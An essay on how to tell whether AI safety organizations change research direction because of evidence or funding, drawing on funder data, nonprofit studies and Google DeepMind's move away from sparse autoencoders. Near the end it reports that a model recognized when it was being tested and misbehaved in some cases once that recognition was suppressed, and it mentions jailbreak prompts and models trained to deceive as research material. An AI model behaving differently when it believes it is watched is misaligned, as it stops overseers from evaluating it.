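# Telling evidence-driven research pivots from funding-driven drift at AI safety organizations

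## What separates a pivot driven by evidence from drift driven by money?

AI safety organizations try to prevent advanced AI from causing serious harm, through technical research or policy work. Many have changed their research direction, meaning the question they work on and their main method for answering it. For example, a lab that set out to explain how neural networks compute may switch to testing models for dangerous abilities, or a theory institute may stop proving theorems and start talking to legislators.

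An AI safety organization may change its research focus because of new evidence about what the research can achieve, or because of money. Outsiders have trouble telling which, because the announcement reads much the same either way. The organization says that its overall goal stands, the world has changed, and the new work now serves that goal best. When 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, moved its focus to AI, it explained that it wanted a strategy responsive to changing events, and that reducing risks from AI was probably the best way to reach its long-standing general goal. That wording doesn't count against 80,000 Hours, since an organization would write the same thing whether it had learned something or its main donor had just acquired a new interest.

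### Who pays

AI safety nonprofits get most of their money from grants. The *ai safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 directory of donors, lists Coefficient Giving (until recently Open Philanthropy), whose money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, as by far the biggest funder. Funders further down the list give much smaller sums. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the investor Jaan Tallinn finances, has recently given $30–40 million a year, and the Long-Term Future Fund makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects.

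The terms of a grant matter as much as its size. A nonprofit may spend a restricted grant only on the purpose the funder named, but it can choose how to spend general operating support. A contract limits the nonprofit even more than a restricted grant does, since it pays for a specified piece of work. When the Ford Foundation changed its priorities in 2026, its president said that the most resilient grantees had been those with more flexible funding, as the Associated Press reported in *The Ford Foundation, one of the world's largest grantmakers, will throw more...*

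Companies get their money from investors and sales. Some are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must also consider a public purpose named in the charter. An organization can switch from one kind of funding to the other. Ought, a nonprofit that began with research on aligning AI with human aims, spun off its research tool Elicit as a public benefit corporation in September 2023 and moved most of its staff there. According to the *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes*, a 2026 survey of the field, Elicit later raised $22 million from investors. Safety teams inside AI companies usually don't answer to an outside funder. Management allocates their salaries and computing time, and outsiders rarely see the budget.

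All of these organizations have a runway, the time they can keep operating on the money they already have.

### Mission and means

Research on nonprofits has a stock phrase for changes of course, "mission drift", and uses it loosely. The encyclopedia entry *Mission Change in Nonprofit Organizations* gives it as a synonym for any shift in a nonprofit's fundamental public purpose. Grimes, Williams and Zhao, in *Anchors Aweigh*, put it in the eye of the beholder: drift is a gap that outsiders perceive between what an organization does and what they take it to stand for. Neither usage says anything about the cause. And changes of stated purpose are far too common to be a symptom of anything in particular. Berlan (2012), in *The Influence of Organizational Characteristics, Environmental Factors and Changes on Nonprofit Missions*, compared the statements of purpose that 48 internationally active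 nonprofits put in their yearly tax filings. Over about twelve years, 44 of the 48 made at least one substantial change. (The analysis was preliminary, and new wording does not always mean new work.)

In *Change Can Be Good*, a working draft, Tremblay-Boire distinguishes mission drift from what she calls mission adaptation. In mission drift, an organization picks its programmes for financial reasons. In mission adaptation, it picks its programmes and refines its mission because its surroundings have changed. This distinction is an improvement because it allows a change to be innocent, but it doesn't quite fit the problem here. Funders are part of an organization's surroundings, and Tremblay-Boire counts a compromise negotiated with a funder as a healthy adaptation. She also uses "drift" for bad changes and "adaptation" for good ones, whereas a question about what caused a change needs neutral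 terms.

Telling a pivot from drift also requires separating an organization's mission from its means. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organizations in the field, says in its 2024 strategy update that its goal has always been for the long-term future to go well, but its means have changed several times. Its founders set it up in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders, came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to making such systems safe. It then spent some years building a community around the subject, took up mathematical theory in 2013, and started a more engineering-heavy programme in 2017. In 2023 it put policy and communications first, with the policy aim of an international halt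 to progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

If an organization can go from trying to speed up AI to trying to stop it without changing its mission, that mission rules out very little. So when an organization says its mission has not changed, it is usually right, but an outsider learns almost nothing about why its methods changed.

### Two counterfactual questions

The useful questions are whether the evidence would have led the organization to change direction if its funding had stayed the same, and whether the change in funding would have done so without the evidence.

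An evidence-driven pivot is a change of research direction that an organization would have made in response to new evidence about a question's importance or tractability (how much progress a given amount of further work should bring), even if the available money had stayed the same. Funding-driven drift is a change of direction that it would have made in response to a change in available money or staff, even without new evidence.

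Larkfield is an invented laboratory where twelve people work on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal computations. One spring, Larkfield's own experiments show that two years of work have explained only a small part of what a mid-sized model does. That same spring, a government agency offers the laboratory a contract, worth twice its yearly budget, to test models for dangerous abilities, and by autumn Larkfield has become a testing laboratory.

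Larkfield might have moved to testing because of the bad results even without the contract, on its old budget and with fewer machines. It might also have declined the contract if there had been no bad results. If both are true, the evidence was enough on its own, and the move was an evidence-driven pivot.

Or perhaps Larkfield had equally bad results two years earlier and carried on, and would have signed the contract even if its research had just had a breakthrough. In that case, the money alone was enough to cause the move, so it was funding-driven drift, even though the bad results were real and would sound like a convincing reason in the announcement.

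The remaining combinations are less clear-cut. Suppose the staff had already agreed to give up interpretability for testing, while the organization had four months of funding left and the agency was the only funder making an offer. Either cause alone would have led to the change. Both definitions then apply, and it is a mistake to keep asking which was the real reason.

Finally, suppose Larkfield's existing grant was restricted to interpretability. The bad results made the staff want to leave the subject, but the grant could not pay for other work. The contract could, but the staff would have refused it if they had still believed in interpretability. Both causes were needed, so neither definition applies. This combination may well be common, since a new direction requires both a reason and funding. It also makes "no" an ambiguous answer to the first question, because a laboratory that would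 not have moved on the evidence alone may have been indifferent to the evidence or unable to afford to act on it.

The yes-or-no question also leaves out differences of degree. Without the contract, Larkfield might have moved three people instead of twelve, or moved them two years later. In that case, evidence explains the direction of the change, and money explains much of its size and speed.

An outsider sees only one history, in which the evidence and the contract both arrived and Larkfield moved. The history with the evidence and no contract did not happen, nor did the one with the contract and no evidence. What is left is indirect: indicators, observable facts that are more likely under one explanation than under the other. The likelihood ratio measures an indicator's strength. If 60 per cent of evidence-driven pivots came with a published account of what failed, and 20 per cent of funding-driven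 ones did, finding such an account would carry a ratio of three to one in favour of evidence. (Those percentages are made up.)

Sincerity doesn't rule out drift either. *From mission drift to practice drift* (2025) describes a kind of drift that an organization's members don't intend, notice or want. People at Larkfield could sincerely deny that the contract had influenced them and still be wrong.

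### Four causal routes

The two questions are meant to show which cause would have been enough to change the research. Evidence and money reach the organization by four main routes.

The most direct route to a pivot is for evidence to change an organization's own judgement of its research. MIRI began an engineering-heavy research push in 2017. In December 2020 Nate Soares wrote that it had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep the institute's main efforts there. MIRI had no successor ready and spent much of the next two years looking for one. This is MIRI's own account, but it fits this route because the institute ended the research direction after making a judgement about tractability.

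Evidence can also lead a funder to change an organization's direction. ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, runs a £59 million programme on mathematical guarantees for AI systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency planned to award £18 million to a single nonprofit for machine-learning research, and paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals. It cancelled the competition shortly before applications closed. The programme's director, David Dalrymple, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the last four or five leading models had each been more capable than he expected, and that many of the abilities he had meant to fund now seemed likely to arrive soon without his money.

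The decision looked different to a team halfway through its proposal, because none of the team's own results had changed and £18 million was gone. If such a team had then switched subjects only because the money was gone, its change would count as funding-driven drift under the two questions, while ARIA's would count as an evidence-driven pivot, and both answers would be right. Anyone making this judgment therefore has to say whose decision they are judging. It also matters whether the funder explains its reasons, because a team that finds them convincing has received evidence too.

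Money can also act with no evidence behind it. Resource dependence theory, on which Tremblay-Boire draws, holds that organizations bend towards whoever supplies what they need to survive, and she infers that a nonprofit with few funders is more exposed than one with many. She asked 52 Canadian charities about it. Fifteen said that at least one funder had tried to impose a new activity or alter an existing one. Only three of the fifteen complied, and one of those later went back. That is less bending than the theory suggests, though she points out that charities may be reluctant to admit to it. The question also cannot catch a charity that guesses what a funder wants and writes its application to match, because then nobody has to impose anything. (How strongly money steers research topics in general is a separate question, and a measurable one.)

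An organization may also change its priorities because it has fewer staff, without finding that the work it cuts back was useless. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2025), a nonprofit that studies how AI might lead to suffering on a vast scale, reported that departures in 2024 and 2025 had affected its community building and that it had given the broader part of that work lower priority.

On the last route, a single outside event changes the evidence and the money together. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022 is the obvious example. MIRI says that the models of that period impressed some of its staff more than they had expected, and that the public and policymakers were more open to arguments about extinction than it had thought. Both are reasons to change direction, but the progress that followed has also made funders more willing to spend. Coefficient Giving reports in *We’re Urgently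 Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. Its two main reasons are that powerful AI may come sooner than many experts had thought and that many new donors may be coming.

These reasons are not independent. Coefficient Giving cites the leading AI companies' revenue growth as a sign that powerful AI is near, and wealth from the same companies funds the donations. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, ties the next wave of safety money to two stock-market listings. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would follow if the leading AI companies lost around 80 per cent of their value within two years, and suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are heavily exposed to AI. One of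 his commenters adds that self-improving AI would probably then be much further off. If they are right, a crash would shrink the grants and weaken the case for urgency at the same time, and an organization that changed direction afterwards could truthfully cite either as the reason.

### Neither label is a verdict

A pivot can be driven by evidence and still be a mistake. Larkfield's bad results, for example, might have come from a bug in its code. People can also disagree about how to respond to sound evidence. In a note to MIRI's update, Lisa Thiergart, then on its staff, disagreed with the decision to rank policy and communications above research. She agreed that a push for regulation could help in the short term, but thought research was MIRI's greater advantage after that. She also expected persuading decision-makers inside AI laboratories to achieve more than new regulation within one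 to three years. Even if she was right, MIRI's move could still have been driven by evidence.

Funding-driven drift can do good. A grantmaker reads proposals and results from dozens of groups and may see sooner than any one of them where work is missing. Grimes and colleagues argue that even a shift that outsiders resent can leave an organization better off, if it handles the shift well. In the dispute over Ought, both sides made arguments that don't depend on why it changed course. The *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* complained that a for-profit company was now built on research that a nonprofit's donors had paid for. Austin Chen, who is friends with Elicit's founders, replied that the donors were probably pleased, since Ought had spent about $10 million, had got back about $8 million by selling its Elicit shares, and had helped create a tool that researchers use.

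### Staying because the money stays

Funding can also keep an organization from changing direction. A grant may sustain work that has stopped producing results, even when everyone there suspects it has. This is the reverse of drift and arguably as wasteful. The test is a variant of the first counterfactual question: would the organization have dropped the direction on the same evidence if its funding had not been tied to it?

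ARIA came close to a mild version of this. Dalrymple had already concluded that he would probably select no team, but it had not occurred to him that he could call off the selection so close to the deadline. The agency's chief technology officer suggested it, asking, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed. He was handing out the money, and as far as his account shows, none of his staff's salaries depended on the competition going ahead. A laboratory whose payroll depends on a restricted grant has a much stronger reason to avoid asking whether to stop.

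Flexible money lets an organization abandon a research direction that isn't working without losing its income, but a long runway also lets it put off finding out that the direction isn't working. Grants in the field have grown large enough for this to matter. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Nothing suggests that either is stuck, and both are expanding. But when the largest funder's commitments grow about sixfold in two years, fewer organizations need to chase contracts to survive, and more can afford to continue research that has stopped working.

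When money keeps an organization from changing its research direction, the organization has no pivot to announce. Anyone who sorts published pivots by cause will therefore miss these cases.

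## How strongly does money steer what researchers work on?

To judge why an organization changed direction, an outsider needs some idea of how easily money changes what researchers study. A pivot that coincides with a grant looks suspicious if a modest grant is usually enough to turn a laboratory to a new subject, but much less so if researchers keep to their subjects whatever they are offered. Economists have studied this question among biomedical scientists, and management researchers have studied it among charities. Neither group studied AI safety, so their findings apply only indirectly.

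### Resource dependence theory

Much of the research on how funders influence organizations goes back to Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik's 1978 book *The External Control of Organizations*. Henderson and Lambert (2017), in *Negotiating for survival*, summarize its argument: an organization can't produce everything it needs to survive, so it gets resources from others, who in return gain some power to direct what it does.

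A funder's power over an organization depends on how large the contribution is, how badly the organization would suffer without it, how much say the funder has over its use, and whether anyone else could replace it. A donor who covers a tenth of a laboratory's budget may have more influence than one who covers half, if that tenth pays for computing time that nobody else will fund.

Funders can also steer an organization through the reports they require, without asking for any change. Staff collect figures for the reports, and managers then make decisions with the figures they have. If a funder asks Larkfield, the invented interpretability laboratory, how many models it tested each quarter, Larkfield's managers will soon know more about their testing than about anything else they do, and testing will start to look like the part of the work that is going well.

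Pfeffer and Salancik thought an organization could comply with a funder, but could also interpret vague criteria so that its existing work meets them, look for funders who already like that work, or reduce its dependence. Henderson and Lambert also cite Mitchell (2014), who found charities refusing restricted grants that didn't suit them and educating their donors. Donor education makes it harder for outsiders to tell what caused a change in direction. If Larkfield persuades its main donor that interpretability has stalled, and the donor then pays for testing, the public record will show a new grant followed by a new direction, although the idea started at Larkfield.

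The theory predicts when pressure should be strongest, but not how strong it will be. Henderson and Lambert note that the link between dependence and its predicted effects has not always been straightforward.

### The price of a new topic

The best estimate of how much money it takes to change what a scientist studies comes from *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020). It is based on funding calls from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest single funder of biomedical research. NIH mostly lets scientists propose their own topics, but it also issues calls on narrow subjects, such as brain tumours in children, and sets aside roughly $2–3 million for each.

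Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, had data on how much money each funding call offered and which scientists applied. An algorithm scored how closely each scientist's earlier publications matched the call by comparing their topics, giving extra weight to rare ones. If scientists skip well-funded calls on unfamiliar subjects and enter smaller ones close to their own work, Myers can infer from those choices how much extra money it would take for them to work on a less familiar subject.

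Getting scientists to change topics takes a lot of money. According to the abstract of Myers's working paper, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), moving a scientist's research by one standard deviation takes a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. One standard deviation is a small move. In his online appendix, Myers gives the example of a team that has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A typical next project for such a team would be about as different from that work as a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV, again in rhesus monkeys. A project one standard deviation closer would be a dengue vaccine in the same species. Getting the team to choose the typical project over the closer one would cost about four times the expected grant.

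Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, estimated that a scientist would expect about $4 million in return for changing 30 per cent of their research, which is more than any common NIH grant provides. Scientists did respond to money, but the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that similarity to their past work mattered far more. Being in the top percentile of similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

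Myers also checked whether winning a targeted grant changes what a scientist later publishes. Because winners tend to be better scientists than losers, Myers compared proposals of equal quality that had different chances of being funded. Their chances can differ because NIH scores proposals in panels organized by scientific field but pays for them out of budgets organized by disease, so one proposal may fall under an institute with less money that year. Winners published more, and their papers were closer to the subject of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years.

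So money does steer what researchers work on at NIH, but only weakly and for a while. We can infer little about motive from this, because the similarity score reflects everything that keeps a scientist on a subject, including equipment, expertise and taste. A scientist who believes the old topic is more important looks the same in the data as one who is reluctant to learn a new technique. Comparing winners with losers also misses any change caused by applying, since the losers had written proposals on the new subject too.

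It probably takes less money to get researchers to change topics in AI safety. Myers attributes part of the cost of switching to laboratory equipment, single pieces of which routinely cost more than $100,000. An interpretability researcher who starts testing models for dangerous abilities can keep using the same models and mostly the same computers. NIH scientists who dislike a call for proposals can send NIH a proposal of their own, but a small safety group with one willing funder has no good alternative. Finally, Myers studied individual scientists, whereas the director of an organization can change its direction by hiring different people, without persuading anyone to change topics.

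His results also suggest that funders who want work on a new topic mostly get it from people already working on something similar. Money can therefore change what a whole field studies even when hardly any scientist changes direction. The same could happen in AI safety if a donor loses interest in one research direction and funds other groups instead. The field's focus would shift a lot, but the only visible change at the groups the donor used to fund may be that some of them close.

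### What happens after a change of topic

Hill and co-authors found in *The pivot penalty in research* (*Nature*, 2025) that the further a piece of work departs from its author's earlier research, the less impact it tends to have. A reviewer of an earlier version praised the data but thought the benefits of pivoting needed more attention (*Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"*, 2025). The reviewer also raised other possible explanations for the penalty, including the timing of rewards and changes in journals' preferences.

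*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) reports a similar penalty for changing discipline in admissions to doctoral programmes. Applicants have few contacts and little reputation to lose, which suggests that losing these doesn't fully explain the penalty established researchers face. A recommendation from someone who publishes in the new discipline seemed to remove about three quarters of the admissions penalty. Applicants who changed discipline and got in were less likely to graduate, and no more likely to produce exceptional work.

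The penalty is mostly a reason not to read too much into results when judging a pivot. It applies whether a scientist moved because of a failed experiment or a contract. If Larkfield's first year of testing goes badly, either explanation would have predicted that, so the likelihood ratio is close to one. The penalty does give researchers a reason not to change direction lightly, but that holds whether they are following money or evidence.

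The size of the penalty for a safety organization is also unclear. Impact in these studies largely means success with other academics, which an organization that writes for legislators or for engineers inside AI companies may not need. AI safety is also a young field, so newcomers have less established expertise to catch up on.

### Do charities' missions follow the money?

Safety nonprofits are organizations rather than single scientists, and the closest thing to a long-run test on organizations is *The Effect of Networks on Organizational Missions* (Koch, Galaskiewicz and Pierson, 2014). It draws on interviews with managers of charities in Minneapolis and St Paul, starting with 229 charities in 1980, and analyzes the 155 that survived into the 1990s with usable data. The researchers coded each charity's mission statement for nine kinds of activity, such as health, education or science,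 and for 13 groups of people it might serve. They then tried to predict each statement from the charity's situation four years earlier.

Koch and colleagues concluded that, at least in their sample, "mission did not follow money." Neither the share of income from government nor reliance on donations and volunteers predicted changes in the statements. In separate models for 17 of the activities and groups, the funding measures had no significant effect in 15. The clearest exception was legal services, which charities were more likely to take up if they depended on public money or donations.

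The activities of a charity's contacts did predict changes in its own. The coefficients imply that a charity whose contacts all listed an activity had about thirteen times the odds of listing it four years later as a charity whose contacts did not list it at all. The corresponding ratio for a charity funded entirely by public money, compared with one that received none, is about 1.3, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

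That comparison is somewhat unfair because the researchers measured what a charity's contacts worked on, but measured only how much of its income came from each type of funder, not what those funders wanted. If a charity drops education and takes up health because its government funder prefers health, the loss and the gain cancel out in the pooled model. The separate models would catch the change only if government funders generally pushed charities in the same direction. Contacts may also carry the influence of money, since Koch and colleagues say that charities hear about new funding opportunities from the organizations they know.

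The categories are also very broad. Larkfield would count as "science" before and after its move to testing, so a study of this kind would record no change. An older study that Koch and colleagues cite shows how much can change within a category. In 1966, R. A. Scott found that programmes for blind people had come to concentrate on blind adults who could get jobs, because donors found them more appealing. The programmes still served blind people, and their mission statements might not have needed to change. The four-year gaps between interviews could also hide shorter-lived changes, and charities that changed course and then closed are missing from the sample.

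Researchers who ask charities directly about money find more influence. Koch and colleagues cite a 1998 survey by Kelly in which nearly a quarter of respondents admitted changing priorities or goals to get a particular contribution. Tremblay-Boire found that three of 52 Canadian charities had given in to a funder's demand. The results differ partly because of wording, since changing a goal to win a gift is a broader category than giving in to a demand.

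Bennett and Savani (2011) studied British charities that depend on government contracts, where one would most expect drift. According to Henderson and Lambert, these charities regarded drift as an inevitable part of such work, but not as a disaster. They offered more than their contracts required and took over strategic responsibility for the activities the state was paying for. But Bennett and Savani defined mission drift as a departure from the original mission that happens because outside funders help set a charity's priorities, so every case of drift is funding-driven by definition. Case studies of charities that already hold contracts also can't show what those charities would have done without the contracts.

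Henderson and Lambert found more mixed results in their own four cases, Scottish charities with yearly incomes between £25,000 and £1 million. The charities could protect their missions despite relying heavily on grants, but they became vulnerable when the balance between money and mission shifted. Funders' influence was easiest to see in accounts and performance measures, as one would expect from the 1978 theory. These charities are closer in income to small safety groups than NIH laboratories are, but four cases don't provide an effect size to apply to safety groups.

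A larger survey found a similar pattern. *Breaking Good* (Meyer, 2025), a review of research on nonprofit management, includes a 2018 survey of 521 Swiss organizations by Hersberger-Langloh and colleagues. Mission drift was more common where organizations faced coercive pressure, which includes demands from bodies they depend on, such as funders and regulators. It was less common where managers had a clear strategy. The researchers surveyed whichever organizations they could reach, and a single survey can't show whether the pressure or the drift came first, since an organization that has already drifted may also be worse at resisting demands.

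### Who pays for safety research, and for what

Funding for AI safety nonprofits is unusually concentrated compared with funding for NIH laboratories or Minnesotan charities. Coefficient Giving's $351 million for 2025 is roughly ten times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund gives in a year. Coefficient Giving's recommended grant to Redwood Research alone comes to about $35 million a year, about as much as the Survival and Flourishing Fund gives to all its grantees combined. A group that lost Coefficient Giving's support would have a hard time replacing it, and resource dependence theory predicts that funders have the most influence when their support is hard to replace.

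Coefficient Giving funds many kinds of work, though, so an organization can change direction considerably and still do research it funds. Its spending is also growing so fast that it needs organizations that can use large sums. A laboratory with a good record can therefore probably set some of its own terms, but a new group with three months of funding left can't.

Smaller philanthropic funders are an alternative mainly for people who need little money. The Long-Term Future Fund's grants go up to about $200,000, a twentieth of the $4 million that Myers calculated for a 30 per cent change of topic. A grant of that size is unlikely to draw an established researcher away from a subject they believe in. It might determine which subject a graduate takes up first, but choosing a first subject isn't a pivot.

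Governments offer larger sums for narrower purposes. Teams that wanted ARIA funding had to work on mathematical guarantees, and could lose their chance at it when one programme director changed his mind. The charities Bennett and Savani studied are the closest comparison for an organization that depends on government contracts.

Elicit has venture funding, and investors expect a product that customers will eventually buy, so Elicit is unlikely to resume Ought's early alignment research unless that research also improves the product. Meyer describes a survey of Flemish nonprofits in which the share of income from selling services was unrelated to how much they did in areas such as advocacy and community building. Research like this offers limited guidance on Elicit because those nonprofits had no shareholders expecting a return.

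AI companies fund safety research mostly by employing researchers, and the salaries they offer also affect nonprofits, which compete for the same people. If a company team loses management's support, its members can't find another funder without leaving. By Pfeffer and Salancik's criteria, these teams are more dependent than any grantee. They are also the hardest for an outsider to assess, because a hidden budget cut can look like a change of scientific opinion.

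### A starting expectation

Myers estimated how much money it takes to make a scientist change research direction. Even if money has only a weak effect, that estimate doesn't show that most pivots follow evidence. An outsider looking at Larkfield already knows that it changed direction and wants to know why.

In a hypothetical group of 100 laboratories, 40 could get money for a different subject in a given year, and two of those (5 per cent) switch to get it. In the same year, ten laboratories get results bad enough to raise doubts about their work, and another two (20 per cent of the ten) switch for that reason. Money then accounts for half of the year's pivots, even though 95 per cent of the laboratories that could get it for a different subject didn't switch. Changing subject is hard, which makes both kinds of switch rare but doesn't show which is more common.

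Nobody has counhow AI safety pivots divide between evidence and funding as causes. The surveys of charities suggest that a minority give way to funders, and people probably under-report it. There is reason to expect somewhat more of it in AI safety, because funding is concentrated and new equipment costs little. A reasonable starting estimate is about a one-in-three chance that the change in funding alone would have produced the pivot. That estimate is a judgement, and the same evidence could support anything from one in ten to a little over one in two. Evidence doesn't account for all of the remaining chance, because some pivots need both causes and others have different causes, such as what an organization's peers are doing.

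A case's place in that range depends on facts that an outsider can often find before reading the organization's explanation. An organization belongs near the bottom if it has flexible money from several donors and two years of runway, and moves to a subject far from its old one. It belongs near the top if it has a single funder and only a few months of money left, and makes a small move to work that the funder pays for.

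## What does an organization's published reasoning show?

An outsider who has a starting estimate usually turns next to the organization's own explanation. Announcements read much the same whatever caused the change, so it helps to ask how hard the explanation would have been to write if the cause had been money.

If Larkfield announces only that the field has moved on, the likelihood ratio is about one. The ratio is higher if the announcement links to the data and describes an experiment in which Larkfield's method explained 12 per cent of a model's behaviour when the staff had hoped for half. A laboratory that moved for the contract could publish that too, but only if it happened to have such a failure to report.

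### Five tests

Five features make an explanation harder to write after a decision made for money.

An organization's published explanation for a pivot should name a specific result. "Progress has been slower than we hoped" fits almost any research programme in any year. A named experiment with numbers can turn out to be wrong, and a laboratory without bad results would have to invent one to give this kind of explanation.

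If evidence drove a pivot, the result should be older than the decision. If Larkfield's director agreed to the contract in March and the experiments ran in June, the experiments didn't cause the move. Most research has weaknesses, and a laboratory that has already decided to leave a line of research will find them easily. Outsiders can usually date a result, but they rarely know when an organization made its decision, and the announcement may come months later.

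An organization that explains a pivot should say what result would have led it to continue its earlier research. This helps show whether the money would have been enough to cause the change without the evidence. If the director wanted the contract regardless, no result would have kept the laboratory on its earlier work. The director could still make one up afterwards, so the statement is much stronger evidence if somebody wrote it down before the experiment.

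An organization's explanation for a pivot should include criticism of its own earlier work. Such criticism does some damage to its reputation, and an organization that moved for money can avoid that damage by saying that the old work was excellent but times have changed. But people who are leaving a subject anyway have a reason to criticize it, since that makes leaving look wise. Self-criticism is therefore most credible when it comes from people whose reputations still depend on the work they are criticizing.

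Finally, other researchers should be able to reproduce the result an organization cites for its pivot. This guards against invented or slanted evidence, but the organization may still have pivoted for another reason.

An explanation that passes all five tests is not five times as strong as one that passes a single test. A team that is used to writing papers will pass several at once out of habit. Theory and policy groups have fewer experiments to cite and will do worse however honest they are. (MIRI explained the failure of its 2017 research push by its leaders' loss of hope in it.)

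### What a sparse autoencoder does

The mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind is a good case for these tests because it explained its reasoning at length twice in 2025. The first explanation was about a tool called the sparse autoencoder (SAE).

When a language model reads text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. In Gemma 2 2B, a small model Google released, the list has 2,304 numbers. A single number rarely corresponds to a single concept. Many researchers suspect that the model represents each concept as a direction, meaning a particular pattern across the whole list, and that it represents far more concepts than there are numbers. This can work because only a few concepts are relevant at any moment.

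An SAE is a second, smaller network that tries to recover those directions. It learns a large dictionary of them, for example 73,728 for Gemma's 2,304 numbers, and has to rebuild each list of activations by adding up only a few entries. In symbols, it approximates the activations x as

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

where each d is a direction from the dictionary and each z is its strength, which is nearly always zero. In the standard version, training minimizes the squared error of the rebuilt list plus a penalty on the total strength, which pushes the SAE to use few entries. Researchers call the entries latents. They look at the texts that activate a latent most strongly and guess its meaning, such as legal terminology or DNA sequences.

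If this worked perfectly, researchers could see which concepts a model was using. But nobody has a list of the model's true concepts to check the dictionary against, so researchers judged SAEs largely by how accurately they rebuilt the activations with a given number of latents. It was unclear what a better score was useful for.

### The harmful-intent experiment

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the DeepMind team published a test of whether SAEs help detect harmful user requests, a task people already want done. They compared SAEs with linear probes, simple classifiers that multiply each activation by a weight learned from labelled examples and add up the results.

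The team trained both kinds of classifier on 4,046 prompts. Some harmful requests came with a jailbreak, which is text meant to trick a model into complying. Some harmless prompts looked harmful, for example by asking how many words a dangerous request contained. The team then tested the classifiers on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and disguises that were not in the training data. It expected SAEs to do better on this test because a classifier that can use only a few meaningful latents should learn the concept of harm itself, while a linear probe has more room to learn quirks of the training prompts.

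The score was the chance that a classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Linear probes scored 1.0 on the training prompts and on new prompts of the same kind, and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A classifier using one SAE latent could not fit the training prompts. One using about 20 latents could, and it also handled similar prompts well, but it did worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones, generally by a small margin. The team had predicted it would do better. The SAEs also seemed to lose relevant information, because a linear probe using their rebuilt activations scored 0.048 lower on the unfamiliar prompts than one using the originals.

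Smith and colleagues announced in the same post that the team was giving basic SAE research lower priority. It would keep using SAEs as a tool and turn to other subjects, such as models deliberately trained to deceive. They called their own results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own." They also based the decision on other groups' negative results and on how few convincing positive results anyone had found.

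### How the March explanation does on the tests

The March post names a specific result. It is harder to check whether the result came before the decision, because the team published both together and outsiders have only the team's account of the order.

Smith and colleagues wrote that SAEs would have looked worth refining if they had beaten the linear probes, or come close while working in a different way. They added that they might return to SAEs if someone made significant progress on the method's main problems. Nobody outside the team saw the first criterion before the result, but the team's conduct fits it. A team looking for an excuse to leave could have stopped at the disappointing first scores, but the researchers suspected that their SAEs had seen too little chat data and tried several ways of retraining them, which closed about half the gap.

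The post's results also counted against its authors' earlier work. Seven of the eight had co-authored Gemma Scope, the large public collection of SAEs used in the experiment. The post included evidence in favour of SAEs too. While inspecting SAE latents, the researchers noticed that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, so a classifier could have identified harmless prompts by detecting questions. They cleaned the data, which probably improved the linear probes they were comparing with SAEs.

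The model and the SAEs are public, so other researchers can repeat most of the experiment. They can't repeat it exactly because some of the unfamiliar prompts came from an internal dataset.

The experiment may also have been a poor test of SAEs. One commenter pointed out that an SAE's output contains less information than the activations it came from, so a linear probe trained on clean examples starts with an advantage. Smith and colleagues had also become unsure whether even an ideal SAE should beat the probe. This objection weakens the case against SAEs more than the case that the results changed the team's mind, because when the team designed the experiment, it expected SAEs to do better.

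How much the results should have changed anyone's mind also depended on what they had hoped for. The researcher Sam Marks replied that he had always treated SAEs as a rough way of grouping activations, so he had little reason to change his view. He agreed that people who had expected a complete and accurate account of a model probably should change theirs a lot. The DeepMind team had been closer to that group.

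### The larger change in December

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the team had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. The team would instead choose problems that matter for making artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) go well, and would measure progress on concrete tasks.

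The team gave three main reasons for the timing. Models had become capable enough to show behaviour worth studying, such as recognizing that someone is testing them. Progress towards full reverse-engineering had disappointed the team. And most existing techniques worked poorly on the behaviour that now mattered, which often involves long chains of reasoning and many steps in a complex environment.

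Its opening example comes from the AI company Anthropic, whose tests found no misbehaviour in its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only because the model had become good at detecting tests. Researchers took the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts and subtracted it while the model ran. The model then misbehaved in about 8 per cent of cases. SAEs did no better than this simple method.

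The example is specific, but it came too late to have started the pivot. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, six months after the DeepMind team put SAE research aside. The team says in a note that its views came from many projects and don't depend on this one. An outsider should therefore treat the example as an illustration and look to the older SAE results for a possible cause.

The self-criticism was harsher than in March. Google DeepMind said the team had made significant tactical errors in its 2024 work on SAEs by judging progress on how well the SAEs reconstructed activations. In a talk the day after publication, the team's leader said of the same work, "I honestly don't think I learned that much in the first half of 2024" (Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*).

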